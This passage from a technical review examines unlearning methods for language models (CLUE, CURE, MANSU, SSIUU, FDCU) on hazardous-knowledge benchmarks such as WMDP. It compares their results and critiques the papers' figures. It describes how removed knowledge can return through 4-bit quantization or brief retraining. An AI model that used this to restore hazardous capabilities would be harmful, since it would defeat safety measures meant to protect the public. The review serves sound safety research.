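CLUE first trains the forget neurons for one epoch using only the forget loss, which rewards refusals in the main experiments. It then trains the conflict neurons for five epochs using both the forget and retain losses. All other weights stay unchanged.

In the worked example, training would change B first and then A. The formula allows A only two values, but A's weights can take many settings, and some may serve the retain task without supporting the forgotten answer. The second stage looks for such a setting.

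### CLUE against four other ways of choosing weights

CLUE tests Zephyr-7B on WMDP's cybersecurity and biosecurity questions, and LLaMA2-7B on SafeRLHF, a set of inappropriate prompts that can draw toxic answers. It leaves out TOFU because TOFU requires first fine-tuning the model on text about invented authors, which would alter the circuits for other tasks.

They paired each forget set with one of four narrow retain tasks at a time: working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande), classifying sentiment (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and evaluating logical expressions (Bool). These tasks have clearer circuits than a general collection of text.

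The comparison included WAGLE, DEPN, MEMIT and PCGU. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that can edit many facts at once, and CLUE describes MEMIT's localisation as causal tracing. PCGU compares gradients on pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as two that differ only in gender, and selects the blocks of weights where the gradients differ most.

The table averages the results over the four retain tasks. Forgetting is 100% minus accuracy on the forget set, "retain" is accuracy on the retain task, and "general" is the average score on a range of other tests. All figures are percentages.

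| Method | Cyber: forgetting | Cyber: retain | Cyber: general | SafeRLHF: forgetting | SafeRLHF: retain | SafeRLHF: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.5 | 67.9 | 62.4 | 29.4 | 72.9 | 66.4 |
| Refusal loss, all weights | 68.1 | 49.7 | 37.0 | 62.4 | 32.2 | 39.7 |
| MEMIT | 67.7 | 52.2 | 37.9 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 40.6 |
| PCGU | 67.7 | 55.2 | 37.4 | 63.8 | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| DEPN | 70.6 | 60.9 | 40.6 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 42.1 |
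| WAGLE | 70.4 | 64.1 | 40.7 | 64.9 | 60.8 | 42.4 |
| CLUE | 72.5 | 79.8 | 42.9 | 68.0 | 76.4 | 44.6 |

CLUE has the best average in every column, but its lead in forgetting is only two to three points. On biosecurity, its forgetting score averaged 63.2%, compared with 61.6% for the refusal loss applied to all weights and 61.2% for WAGLE. Blind guessing on WMDP would score about 75% on this measure, which CLUE comes close to on cybersecurity but not on biosecurity.

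CLUE's cybersecurity gain may be overstated. The original Zephyr-7B scores 44.5% for forgetting in this comparison but 56.0% in the tests by Jia and colleagues, although the two studies differ by less than a point on biosecurity. Measured from 56.0%, CLUE's gain would be about 16 points instead of 28, but the ranking of the methods would stay the same.

CLUE also updates a large share of the model's parameters, 55% to 58%, compared with 74% to 79% for DEPN and MEMIT, about 86% for PCGU and 90% for WAGLE. The original DEPN switched off only 200 neurons, so the version tested here is a very different method. In a further test with SST-2 as the retain task, the localisation methods were given equal shares of the parameters, from 10% to 90%. CLUE still did best, so its advantage doesn't come only from the size of its mask.

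### What the retain and general scores measure

During cybersecurity unlearning with CLUE, accuracy on Winogrande rose from 72.9% to 99.2%, whereas a method that only preserved existing abilities would have left it near its original value. Accuracy rose because the retain loss trains the model on Winogrande, so the retain score measures new learning as well as preservation.

That learning carried over poorly. The same unlearned model scored only 61.0% on Winogrande when it was used as a general test. Training also did not always make up for the damage. Accuracy on RTE fell from 70.3% to 52.8% during biosecurity unlearning, and accuracy on logical expressions fell in both WMDP experiments.

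All the methods look worse on general utility. With CLUE, general utility dropped from 62.4% to between 38.8% and 49.9% on WMDP, depending on the forget set and the retain task. After cybersecurity unlearning with CLUE, MMLU accuracy was between 24% and 41%, where guessing gives 25%. A model that has lost so much general knowledge may fail hazardous questions for reasons that have little to do with precise localisation.

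WAGLE also did much worse here than in its own study, with MMLU accuracy between 27% and 38%, whereas Jia and colleagues had kept it above 50% on the same model. A narrow retain task does little to preserve other knowledge. The refusal loss may have added to the damage. Jia and colleagues had rejected it for WMDP because forcing refusals on plain text made the model forget unrelated knowledge. Both methods were tested under these conditions, but the comparison doesn't show how well WAGLE can perform.

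In a test with MMLU as the retain set, CLUE forgot more than WAGLE and preserved nearly as much general ability. Another test combined up to ten narrow tasks. Adding tasks improved general utility but reduced forgetting, because more components became conflict neurons. With seven tasks, general utility exceeded the level reached with MMLU.

### What the ablations leave untested

The ablations used cybersecurity as the forget set and SST-2 as the retain task.

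| Version | Forgetting | Retain | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLUE | 73.3 | 91.0 | 38.8 |
| No first stage | 68.8 | 90.3 | 37.7 |
| All weights trained in the second stage | 72.8 | 64.6 | 33.5 |
| Conflict neurons first, then forget neurons | 70.9 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| Gradient ascent in both stages | 71.2 | 38.1 | 36.2 |
| NPO in both stages | 72.4 | 81.7 | 38.1 |

Training the forget neurons separately accounts for 4.5 points of forgetting. Restricting the second stage to the conflict neurons has a larger effect, preserving 26.4 points on the retain task. The order also matters, perhaps because finishing with the forget loss alone undoes some of what the model has just learned from the retain loss.

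None of these versions removes the gate labels, replaces the solver with a simple comparison of the two circuits, or selects random components in the same proportions. It is therefore unclear how much the logic contributes. At an OR gate in the forget circuit, the solver marks for editing every input the search has found, so whether CLUE catches redundant pathways depends on the search rather than the solver. The logic can spare components only at AND gates in the forget circuit and OR gates in the retain circuit.

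CLUE found that larger, more faithful circuits led to more forgetting. A larger circuit might include more of the redundant pathways, but it also gives CLUE more weights to train, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The labels show that the forget and retain circuits overlap heavily. For cybersecurity, 4% to 16% of components were forget neurons and 32% to 44% were conflict neurons, depending on the retain task. The shares for biosecurity differed from these by less than 0.2 percentage points for every retain task. This may be because both forget circuits mainly capture how the model answers multiple-choice questions, not what it knows about either subject.

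After cybersecurity unlearning, the share of forget neurons rose to between 9% and 19%, and the share of conflict neurons fell to between 16% and 35%. CLUE interprets this as evidence that training separated the forget and retain circuits. However, a circuit search finds a circuit that reproduces the model's current behavior. If the unlearned model refuses the questions, the new forget circuit may just produce the refusals, and the old pathways could still exist outside it.

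### CURE: separating circuits in recommendation models

*CURE*, by a separate team (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler division without gates or a solver. It applies unlearning to recommendation, where a language model reads a user's history and predicts, yes or no, whether the user will like a film or book. Unlearning has to remove selected entries from the training data, for example when a user asks a company to delete them.

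CURE, released in April 2026, scores every edge with a first-order gradient estimate. One version estimates the effect of setting the edge's signal to zero, and the other, similar to EAP, estimates the effect of replacing it with the signal from a history that differs by one item. CURE then builds a forget circuit and a retain circuit from the highest-scoring edges and compares them.

CURE updates components found only in the forget circuit using the forget loss, and those found only in the retain circuit using the retain loss, whereas CLUE leaves its retain neurons unchanged. CURE updates shared components using both losses and adjusts the gradients when they conflict. For example, if the forget gradient is (−1, 0) and the retain gradient is (1, 1), their first entries have opposite signs. CURE removes the part of the retain gradient that opposes the forget gradient, leaving (0, 1), and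 adjusts the forget gradient in the same way before combining them.

Chen and colleagues tested CURE with GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B on film and book ratings, using 20% of the training data as the forget set. They compared CURE with a retrained model, which the CLUE team did not have. On book ratings with GPT-2, CURE's accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 70.9% for the retrained model.

Its answers on the forgotten data were also closer to the retrained model's than those of any rival. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the retrained model was 0.98, compared with more than 3.7 for both ROME and WISE, which adds new parameters in later layers. These figures must have been scaled up, because Jensen–Shannon divergence normally cannot exceed 1.

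On book ratings with Llama-2, the more accurate version of CURE took 4,100 seconds, compared with 128,000 for retraining and 13,600 for E2URec, an earlier unlearning method for recommendation models. CURE was 3.3 times as fast as E2URec there, but only 1.9 times as fast on film ratings with the same model. PCGrad, another baseline, also adjusts conflicting gradients but doesn't look for circuits. It did worse than CURE on both accuracy and divergence, which suggests that dividing the components helps.

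But CURE has no protection against redundant pathways. Like EAP, it can miss every input to an OR gate when it builds the forget circuit. Chen and colleagues didn't run a relearning test either. Similar answers from the unlearned and retrained models can't show whether a missed pathway still holds the deleted history.

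## Circuit-restricted unlearning that survives quantization: MANSU

Companies often quantize a model before deploying it, rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory. This rounding can bring back unlearned knowledge even when nobody is trying to recover it. MANSU (Mechanistic-Aligned Null-Space Unlearning), released in May 2026, tries to prevent this by editing only a circuit and making each change large enough to survive the rounding.

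### How rounding brings text back

Researchers usually run unlearning with 16 bits per weight. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so many nearby weights become identical. The simplest scheme with $N$ bits is

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the step between neighbouring values and $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group. If that is 0.8, the 4-bit step is 0.1. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.32 to 0.29. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values stay different.

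Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this on MUSE. Models unlearned with methods that include a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

On the news articles, for example, the model unlearned using NPO with a retain loss had a verbatim memory score of 0.3, which rose to 33.2 after 4-bit quantization. The original model scored 58.4 before quantization and 34.2 after, so the quantized unlearned model had almost as much verbatim memory as the quantized original. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that after standard unlearning, over 99.9% of weights still round to the same 4-bit value as before.

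### A bound on the change per weight

The MANSU team argues that any method that spreads its update over the whole model will have this problem. The total change has to stay small to protect the retain set. If its length is at most $\varepsilon$ and all $d$ weights change by the same amount, then

$$\|\Delta\theta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta\theta_i^2}=\sqrt{d}\,|\Delta\theta_i|\le\varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad |\Delta\theta_i|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}$$

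For a model with 8 billion weights, the team's limit is about $2.2\times10^{-6}$, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.2. They give the quantization step as $8.4\times10^{-4}$, nearly 400 times as large. The root-mean-square changes they measured were also small, at $1.21\times10^{-6}$ for gradient ascent on every weight and $2.12\times10^{-5}$ for gradient ascent on three MLP layers.

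Restricting the update to a circuit isn't enough to make it survive quantization. MANSU trains five MLP layers, which hold about 11% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Spreading the same total change ($\varepsilon=0.2$) evenly over those layers changes each weight by about $6.7\times10^{-6}$, still far below the quantization step. The same total could change only about 57,000 weights by a full step.

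### Small changes don't always disappear

A change much smaller than the quantization step can still alter a weight's rounded value if the weight is close to a rounding boundary, so comparing the change with the step is also too simple. With a step of 0.1, lowering a weight from 0.251 to 0.249 changes its rounded value from 0.3 to 0.2. If many weights each fall by a hundredth of a step, about one in a hundred crosses a boundary and falls by a whole step, so the average change is about the same after rounding.

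*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) makes this argument and traces much of the problem to how training software stores weights. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, a weight of 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006. Rounding erases an update of 0.00001, leaving the weight at 0.01, and this can happen again at every later step.

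Yuan and Yuan found that the code Zhang and colleagues used left about 83% of the weights unchanged. Nearly all the weights that changed were close to zero, where some 4-bit formats map a wide range of weights to a few values. Yuan and Yuan then switched to stochastic rounding, which would move the weight in the example by 0.00006 about one time in six, preserving the change on average.

To avoid models that had forgotten too much, they compared checkpoints from early in training. Rounding to the 4-bit format FP4 raised verbatim memory by 24.9 points with ordinary storage and by 2.1 points with stochastic rounding. With NF4, the format used in MANSU's tests, the rise with ordinary storage was only 5.3 points. They found no severe recovery on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

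This may also affect MANSU's comparisons. The MANSU team ran the rival methods in the open-unlearning codebase on a single GPU. Yuan and Yuan found that the codebase's default single-GPU settings freeze 88% to 95% of the weights. If the team kept those settings, the tiny updates they measured may partly reflect the storage format.

### MANSU's three phases

MANSU first locates the circuit using 50 questions from the forget set. Each clean prompt ends with the right answer, and its corrupted version ends with a wrong one. MANSU scores the model's edges with EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over blends of two prompts. It then adds up the absolute scores of the edges entering each MLP layer and selects the five layers with the highest totals. For biosecurity in Llama-3.1-8B, these are layers 30, 14, 31, 19 and 29 (layer 31 is the last). The "circuit" that MANSU edits therefore consists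 of five whole MLP layers and no attention heads.

In the second phase, MANSU trains those layers by gradient ascent on the forget set. A penalty discourages changes in the model's output on a sample of MMLU questions. MANSU also uses each weight's average squared gradient to estimate how much performance on the retain set depends on it, and freezes the weights with high values. This estimate ignores interactions between weights.

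The last phase enforces a minimum size $\delta$ for each change:

$$\Delta\theta_i\leftarrow\delta\,\frac{\Delta\theta_i}{|\Delta\theta_i|}\qquad\text{if } 0<|\Delta\theta_i|<\delta$$

Weights that training left unchanged keep their old values. The main experiments on Llama use $\delta=8.4\times10^{-4}$, the value the team compares with its bound. This is only about 70% of the narrowest gap between NF4 values in a typical group of weights from these layers, and the gaps are wider for larger weights. A change of this size can therefore still disappear when the weight is rounded, depending on where the weight lies between two rounding boundaries.

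This last phase probably determines the size of almost every weight change, while training in effect determines its direction. Training lasts at most 30 steps with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and the optimiser, AdamW, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. The total change from training is therefore around $3\times10^{-5}$ at most, so the last phase must enlarge it at least 28 times to reach $\delta$.

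The team's formula enlarges small changes, but they also write that weights with small changes return to their original values. With these settings, resetting those weights would erase almost the whole edit, so the formula is the more plausible version.

### What the 3.2% counts

The team reports a circuit size of about 3.2% of the model, counting only weights whose final values differ from the originals. Each MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, or about 176 million weights, so the circuit's five layers hold 881 million, which is 11% of the model. For a variant with ten layers, the team reports 6.4%, although those layers hold 22% of the weights.

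However, the paper's figure of 6.6% for the rival method, which trains three MLP layers, counts every weight in those layers. By the same count, MANSU trains a larger part of the model.

The 3.2% is about 257 million weights. If each changes by at least $\delta$, the total change has a length of at least 13, compared with about 0.2 in the bound, so MANSU's edit is far larger than the argument for the bound allows, even though it is restricted to five layers.

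### Results on WMDP and MUSE

The table compares MANSU with NPO, which updates every weight, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B. All figures are percentages. Lower is better except for MMLU, where the original Llama scored 60.3 and the original Qwen 74.1. Random guessing scores 25 on WMDP.

| Model and forget set | Original | MANSU, 16-bit | MANSU, 4-bit | MANSU, MMLU | NPO, 16-bit | NPO, 4-bit | NPO, MMLU |
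|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biosecurity | 76.3 | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| Llama, chemistry | 53.3 | 33.3 | 30.7 | 58.4 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 53.8 |
| Llama, cybersecurity | 47.7 | 32.3 | 31.3 | 58.6 | 34.0 | 34.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama, MUSE | 36.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 59.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 55.3 |
| Qwen, biosecurity | 80.3 | 61.7 | 58.1 | 72.9 | 28.3 | 32.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen, chemistry | 56.0 | 30.7 | 27.4 | 71.4 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 51.5 |
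| Qwen, cybersecurity | 53.7 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 72.1 | 36.0 | 39.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, MUSE | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 73.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 72.8 |

MANSU's forgetting survived quantization in all eight tests, and its scores on the forget set fell slightly. The team attributes this drop to rounding, which can enlarge a change that crosses a rounding boundary.

The forgetting was often incomplete or imprecise. On biosecurity, Llama's accuracy fell 33 points on the questions it was supposed to forget but stayed 18 points above chance. It also fell 24 points, from 76.3% to 52.3%, on the WMDP questions it was supposed to retain. NPO, which doesn't use a circuit, did almost as well on biosecurity, and its forgetting also survived quantization.

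A small difference between the 16-bit and 4-bit scores can also hide weak forgetting. MANSU lowered Qwen's cybersecurity score by only 4 points before quantization. Quantization restored some of the knowledge that NPO had removed, but NPO's 4-bit score was still 7 points lower than MANSU's, with almost the same MMLU accuracy. On MUSE, Qwen scored only 2.4% before unlearning, so there was almost no knowledge to remove.

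Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. In the main results, SimNPO reduced Llama's biosecurity score to 25.0% but left MMLU accuracy at only 29.5%. A second table for the same model and subject gives a biosecurity score of 24.3%, or 24.7% after 4-bit quantization, and MMLU accuracy of 55.3%. If the second table is right, SimNPO removed far more biosecurity knowledge than MANSU, its effect survived quantization, and it preserved nearly as much general knowledge.

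MANSU's own MMLU score is uncertain too. For the main setting, a table that varies $\delta$ lists an accuracy of 57.3% but a drop of 11.5 points, which would mean an accuracy of 48.8%. The neighbouring settings scored 50.1% and 47.9%, so 48.8% fits the pattern better. MMLU is also a favourable test for MANSU, because MANSU's training penalises changes on other MMLU questions.

### Random and inverse circuits

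The team also tested versions of MANSU with one part changed, using Llama and biosecurity. The last column shows Circuit Attribution Divergence (CAD), the team's measure of whether unlearning has dismantled the circuit. They compute it by rerunning EAP-IG on the unlearned model and measuring the relative change in the original forget circuit's scores. A CAD of 0 means the scores are unchanged, and 1 means they have fully collapsed. The other columns are percentages.

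| Version | Forget, 16-bit | Forget, 4-bit | Retain questions | MMLU | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 52.3 | 57.3 | 1.143 |
| No minimum change | 51.3 | 50.5 | 48.9 | 47.1 | 1.091 |
| No mask for the retain set | 45.1 | 43.2 | 46.1 | 44.9 | 1.063 |
| Random circuit | 50.0 | 47.6 | 47.1 | 47.0 | 0.743 |
| Inverse circuit | 55.1 | 57.9 | 44.1 | 45.1 | 0.511 |
| Whole model, with minimum change | 69.7 | 71.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 0.672 |

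The random circuit consists of five randomly chosen MLP layers, and the inverse circuit consists of the five lowest-scoring ones. The team presents these controls as a direct rebuttal of two earlier studies, one by Lee, Hwang and colleagues and the other by Guo and colleagues.

The results do suggest that the choice of layers matters. MANSU forgot 7 points more with its own circuit than with the random one and 12 points more than with the inverse one. But the random circuit still achieved 79% of the full reduction, and its forgetting survived quantization. Even the five lowest-ranked layers achieved 64% of the reduction before quantization.

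The evidence is also thin. The team drew only one random circuit, and for chemistry and cybersecurity they report only its CAD scores, not its forget accuracy. They describe a test of 100 forget questions, but a score of 76.3% is impossible with 100 questions and would fit 229 correct answers out of 300. Even with 300 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points.

The controls also don't contradict Lee and colleagues' main result, because that experiment compared two regions spread over the same layers, while MANSU compares different layers.

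The MANSU team describes both studies as negative results for localisation, but Guo and colleagues criticised output tracing, which includes EAP-IG, not the editing of lookup layers. MANSU's biosecurity circuit includes none of layers 2 to 8, where Guo and colleagues placed the lookup for sports facts in Llama-3-8B. It does include the model's last three layers, which are more likely to help produce the answer.

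On WMDP, MANSU uses multiple-choice questions both to find the circuit and to test forgetting. The team's four success criteria do not include resistance to relearning. The rebuttal therefore does not address whether MANSU removed the fact or only disrupted one way of retrieving it.

The other rows also weaken the team's explanation of why MANSU survives quantization. Without a minimum change, the model forgot less, but quantization did not restore what it had forgotten. With a minimum change across the whole model, accuracy rose by 1.3 points after quantization. In these tests, large changes were neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent recovery, though they may help.

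### Surviving quantization without a circuit

Gradient-based attribution can also produce forgetting that survives quantization. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, selects the modules with the largest gradients on the forget set and trains them with a higher learning rate. In tests on the Harry Potter novels, adding SURE to NPO with a retain loss reduced the 4-bit verbatim memory score from 66.0 to 0.0, but also lowered the 4-bit knowledge score on the retain set from 53.2 to 43.2.

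*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on TOFU with LoRA matrices. In one run, 4-bit rounding raised accuracy on the forget set from 2.8% to 26.2% for gradient ascent, but only from 1.1% to 5.1% for SalUn. SalUn was less reliable over three runs, averaging 10.0% after rounding. These results come from rounding the LoRA matrices separately, and the recovery didn't occur when the matrices were merged into the model and the model was quantized to NF4.

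Other methods don't score weights. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the update in LoRA matrices so that more of it survives rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a verbatim memory score of only 5.79 on MUSE's news articles after 4-bit rounding. *KUDA* (2026) changes the model's internal representations. Its forgetting largely survived 4-bit rounding on MUSE and WMDP, although the rounding somewhat reduced general performance.

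### What CAD can see

CAD is meant to distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing an answer, but an imprecise edit can also score high. On biosecurity, Llama's CAD was 1.433 with SimNPO and 1.143 with MANSU. The team attributes SimNPO's higher score to widespread damage, because SimNPO changed activations outside the circuit by an average of 87%, compared with 14% for MANSU. They therefore treat a high CAD as evidence of removal only when activations outside the circuit change little.

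CAD values above 1 are also hard to interpret. If every edge's score fell to zero, the relative change would be 1. A higher CAD means some scores changed sign or grew. For example, a score that goes from 0.4 to −0.2 has changed by 1.5 times its original size, but the edge still affects the answer.

The comparison with the gradient-based baselines has another problem. For all five baselines, on both models and all four forget sets, CAD equals the average change in activations inside the circuit to three decimal places. The team says the values match because edits to the whole model affect both measures equally, but one of the five methods edits only three layers. CAD is also calculated from gradients as well as activations, so 40 such matches are hard to explain this way.

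CAD also favours MANSU by design. MANSU uses EAP-IG to choose which layers to edit, and CAD uses it to judge the edit, so an edit to other layers is likely to score lower. This is close to the circularity that *LACUNA* criticises.

CAD scores only the original circuit, which is its most important limitation for redundant pathways. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both feed the toy OR gate, but the circuit includes only $x$, perhaps because the layer containing $y$ ranked sixth. EAP-IG initially gives each a score of 1/2. If unlearning removes $x$, its score falls to 0, and CAD shows a full collapse. But the gate stays active through $y$, whose score rises to 1 because the gate now depends on it alone. CAD leaves out this rise because $y$ is outside the original circuit. This is an inference from CAD's definition, and the MANSU team did not test such a case.

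Forget accuracy would reveal the surviving route in this toy example, but perhaps not in a real model. MANSU's edits to Llama include the last three layers, and those edits could block an answer arriving by a parallel route without changing the weights that produce it. CAD could then be high and forget accuracy low even though the second route remained intact. To look for that route, researchers would need to search the whole unlearned model again, including the edges that the first search left out.

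## Suppression instead of removal: attribution after unlearning

A model can stop giving an answer because the components that produced it are gone, or because something new outweighs them. CAD, the MANSU team's measure, checks only the circuit found before unlearning. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored neurons throughout the model before and after unlearning, and found that common methods mostly add influences that oppose the answer.

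### Positive and negative contributions

Their score is the activation of neuron $i$ at token $k$, multiplied by the slope of the answer's probability:

$$A_{i,k}=h_{i,k}\cdot\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

A "neuron" here is any single number in the output of an attention or MLP matrix. Its score is positive if it supports the answer $y$ and negative if it opposes it. Yang and colleagues compared each neuron's highest and lowest scores across tokens before and after unlearning. Positive scores should shrink if unlearning erases knowledge, while negative scores should become more negative if it only hides knowledge. The researchers call neurons that become suppressors in this way "spurious unlearning neurons".

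The difference matters when someone trains the model again. The invented scores below add up to the strength of the answer.

| State | Supporting neuron | Opposing neuron | Answer | Answer if the opposition halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Erased | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppressed | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

The main tests used Llama-3.2 3B and FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about 200 celebrities. With most methods, negative influence grew much more than positive influence fell. After gradient difference, positive influence fell only in the last layers. The new suppressors appeared mainly in attention's query and key matrices, where they can stop one token from drawing on another. The negative scores changed during unlearning. Negative scores alone would not be evidence that unlearning caused suppression, since Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights in models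 that had not undergone unlearning.

Positive scores grew too, often in the same layers as the negative ones. Part of this growth may come from the formula. For a one-token answer, the slope of $P$ contains the factor $P(1-P)$, which is about 0.01 when $P=0.99$ and 0.25 when $P=0.5$. Lowering $P$ from 0.99 to 0.5 could therefore make scores of both signs about 25 times as large without any neuron changing its role. Redundancy could also contribute, because removing one input to an OR gate raises the other's score.

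### SSIUU: penalising new suppressors

Yang and colleagues designed SSIUU (Suppressing Spurious Unlearning Neurons for Robust Unlearning) to discourage this opposition. It adds a penalty to the gradient difference loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{GD}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in\mathcal I^-}\left(A_i^{\,t-1}-A_i^{\,t}\right)^2$$

The sum covers the weights with negative scores at training step $t$. To save computation, $A_i$ is now the weight times the slope of $P$ with respect to that weight, much like DEL's score with the sign kept. Weights that support the answer are not penalized, so training can still reduce their contribution.

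The penalty compares each step with the previous one, not with the original model. If a score goes from 0 to −1 in one step, the penalty is 1 before multiplying by $\lambda$. If it reaches −1 in 100 equal steps, the penalties add up to only 0.01. SSIUU therefore restrains sudden suppression much more than gradual suppression.

For the relearning test, the team retrained each model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. They also retrained models on ordinary instruction-following data. The table shows the percentage of forgotten answers that returned. Every method starts from 0% because the test uses only questions that the unlearned model got wrong.

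| Method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% | Llama, other data | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 30% | Qwen, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 46.7 | 15.3 | 47.6 | 58.8 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
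| KLUE | 57.1 | 63.0 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 47.9 | 22.7 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

SSIUU did best in every column, though its lead over NPO on Llama is small. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%, and scores well below that are weak evidence of recovered knowledge. The forget set has only about 33 questions, so each is worth at least three percentage points.

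KLUE, the localised method in this comparison, trains only 10% of the MLP neurons. Retraining on part of the forget set brought back more of the answers after KLUE than after gradient difference on the whole model, so localisation alone did not prevent recovery.

On TOFU, retraining on 10% of the forget set raised word overlap with the forgotten answers from 17.8 to 31.8 for SSIUU and from 19.3 to 45.4 for gradient difference. After retraining on instruction-following data, overlap was about 21 for both methods.

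Attribution scores also changed less during retraining in models unlearned with SSIUU. The correlation between scores before and after retraining was 0.99, compared with 0.87 for NPO and 0.73 for gradient ascent. This fits the idea that retraining disrupts fragile suppressors, but it is indirect evidence. A more direct test would switch off the suppressors in an unlearned model and check whether the answers return.

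*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers another explanation for why forgotten facts return. It argues that unlearning mainly suppresses the standard wording of an answer. On TOFU, unlearned models still supplied the forgotten author's name about 90% of the time when the prompt contained the rest of the sentence.

### Holding back weights that don't support the answer

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SSIUU on WMDP in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*. They unlearned the forget set from Llama-3-8B, then retrained the model on a fifth of it. After retraining, the model unlearned with SSIUU scored 35.2% on biosecurity and 35.6% on cybersecurity. The accuracy of the model unlearned with gradient ascent rose to 52.4% and 59.6%.

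Their own method, FDCU, holds back updates to weights whose initial score is zero or negative, so that training can't easily turn them into suppressors. FDCU reached 32.5% and 27.4% after retraining. CIR has no such rule but protects representations shared with other knowledge, and it did about as well, at 33.4% and 27.1%. Blocking suppressors may therefore be only one way to make forgetting last.

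FDCU's rule is also a poor fit for redundant pathways because it protects weights with zero gradient, including those that feed an OR gate or a dormant backup.

In a separate test on refusing harmful requests, FDCU's refusal rate fell from 91.0% to 88.6% after retraining. Without the rule, it fell from 90.5% to 81.2%. With a random mask, the rate started lower, at 82.1%, but fell only to 79.6%. The rule helped the model refuse more often, but the random mask was just as resistant to retraining.

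### Networks with readable weights

Attribution gives indirect evidence of what a model stores. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two-layer networks with readable weights. Each network learned a logical formula. One such formula is true if at least one of four clauses holds, and each clause holds only if its four inputs are all on. "Positive" neurons have large weights on a clause's inputs, and "negative" neurons suppress false positives.

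The researchers treated one clause as the concept to forget. They tuned three methods until the network no longer detected that clause but still detected the others. The first method was gradient ascent. The second subtracted a task vector, the change in weights produced by extra training on the clause, from the original network's weights. The third, distillation, trained a new network to imitate the original using no data on the target clause.

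They then measured the cosine distance between the clause's original and edited weights, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. The last column shows how often the network could detect at least 80% of the target examples again after training only on the other clauses.

| Method | Distance, positive neurons | Distance, negative neurons | Clause recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
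| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 0% |

Gradient ascent and the task vector left the clause's code almost unchanged, even though the network had stopped detecting the clause. The distance for distillation is harder to interpret because a new network can place the same clause in different neurons, so its distance might be close to 1 even if it had learned the clause. The distilled network's failure to recover the clause is better evidence of removal.

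Kodama and colleagues also compared the direction of retraining with the direction back to the original weights. After task-vector unlearning, on average 91% to 100% of the size of the weight change during retraining lay along that line, which they interpret as a reversal of the edit. However, the measure ignores whether the weights move towards the original weights or away from them. The inputs of a clause also play interchangeable roles, so many kinds of training might move their weights together.

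Their definition of recovery doesn't count false alarms, so a network that answered "true" more often could pass. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show why false alarms matter in *Hidden, Not Deleted*. They trained a small network to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained it to stop reporting feature B, which shared an axis with feature A. One attempted repair made B's output larger, but the output was larger still when only A was present, so the AUC for detecting B was 0.159, far below chance.

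Restoring a single bias, a constant added before the output, raised the AUC from 0.505 to 0.815 when training had changed only the output stage. When training could also change the compressed representation, restoring the bias gave an AUC of only 0.501, and a linear probe found almost nothing. A more flexible probe still detected B with an AUC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. A failed recovery test is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

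### Does activation geometry predict recovery?

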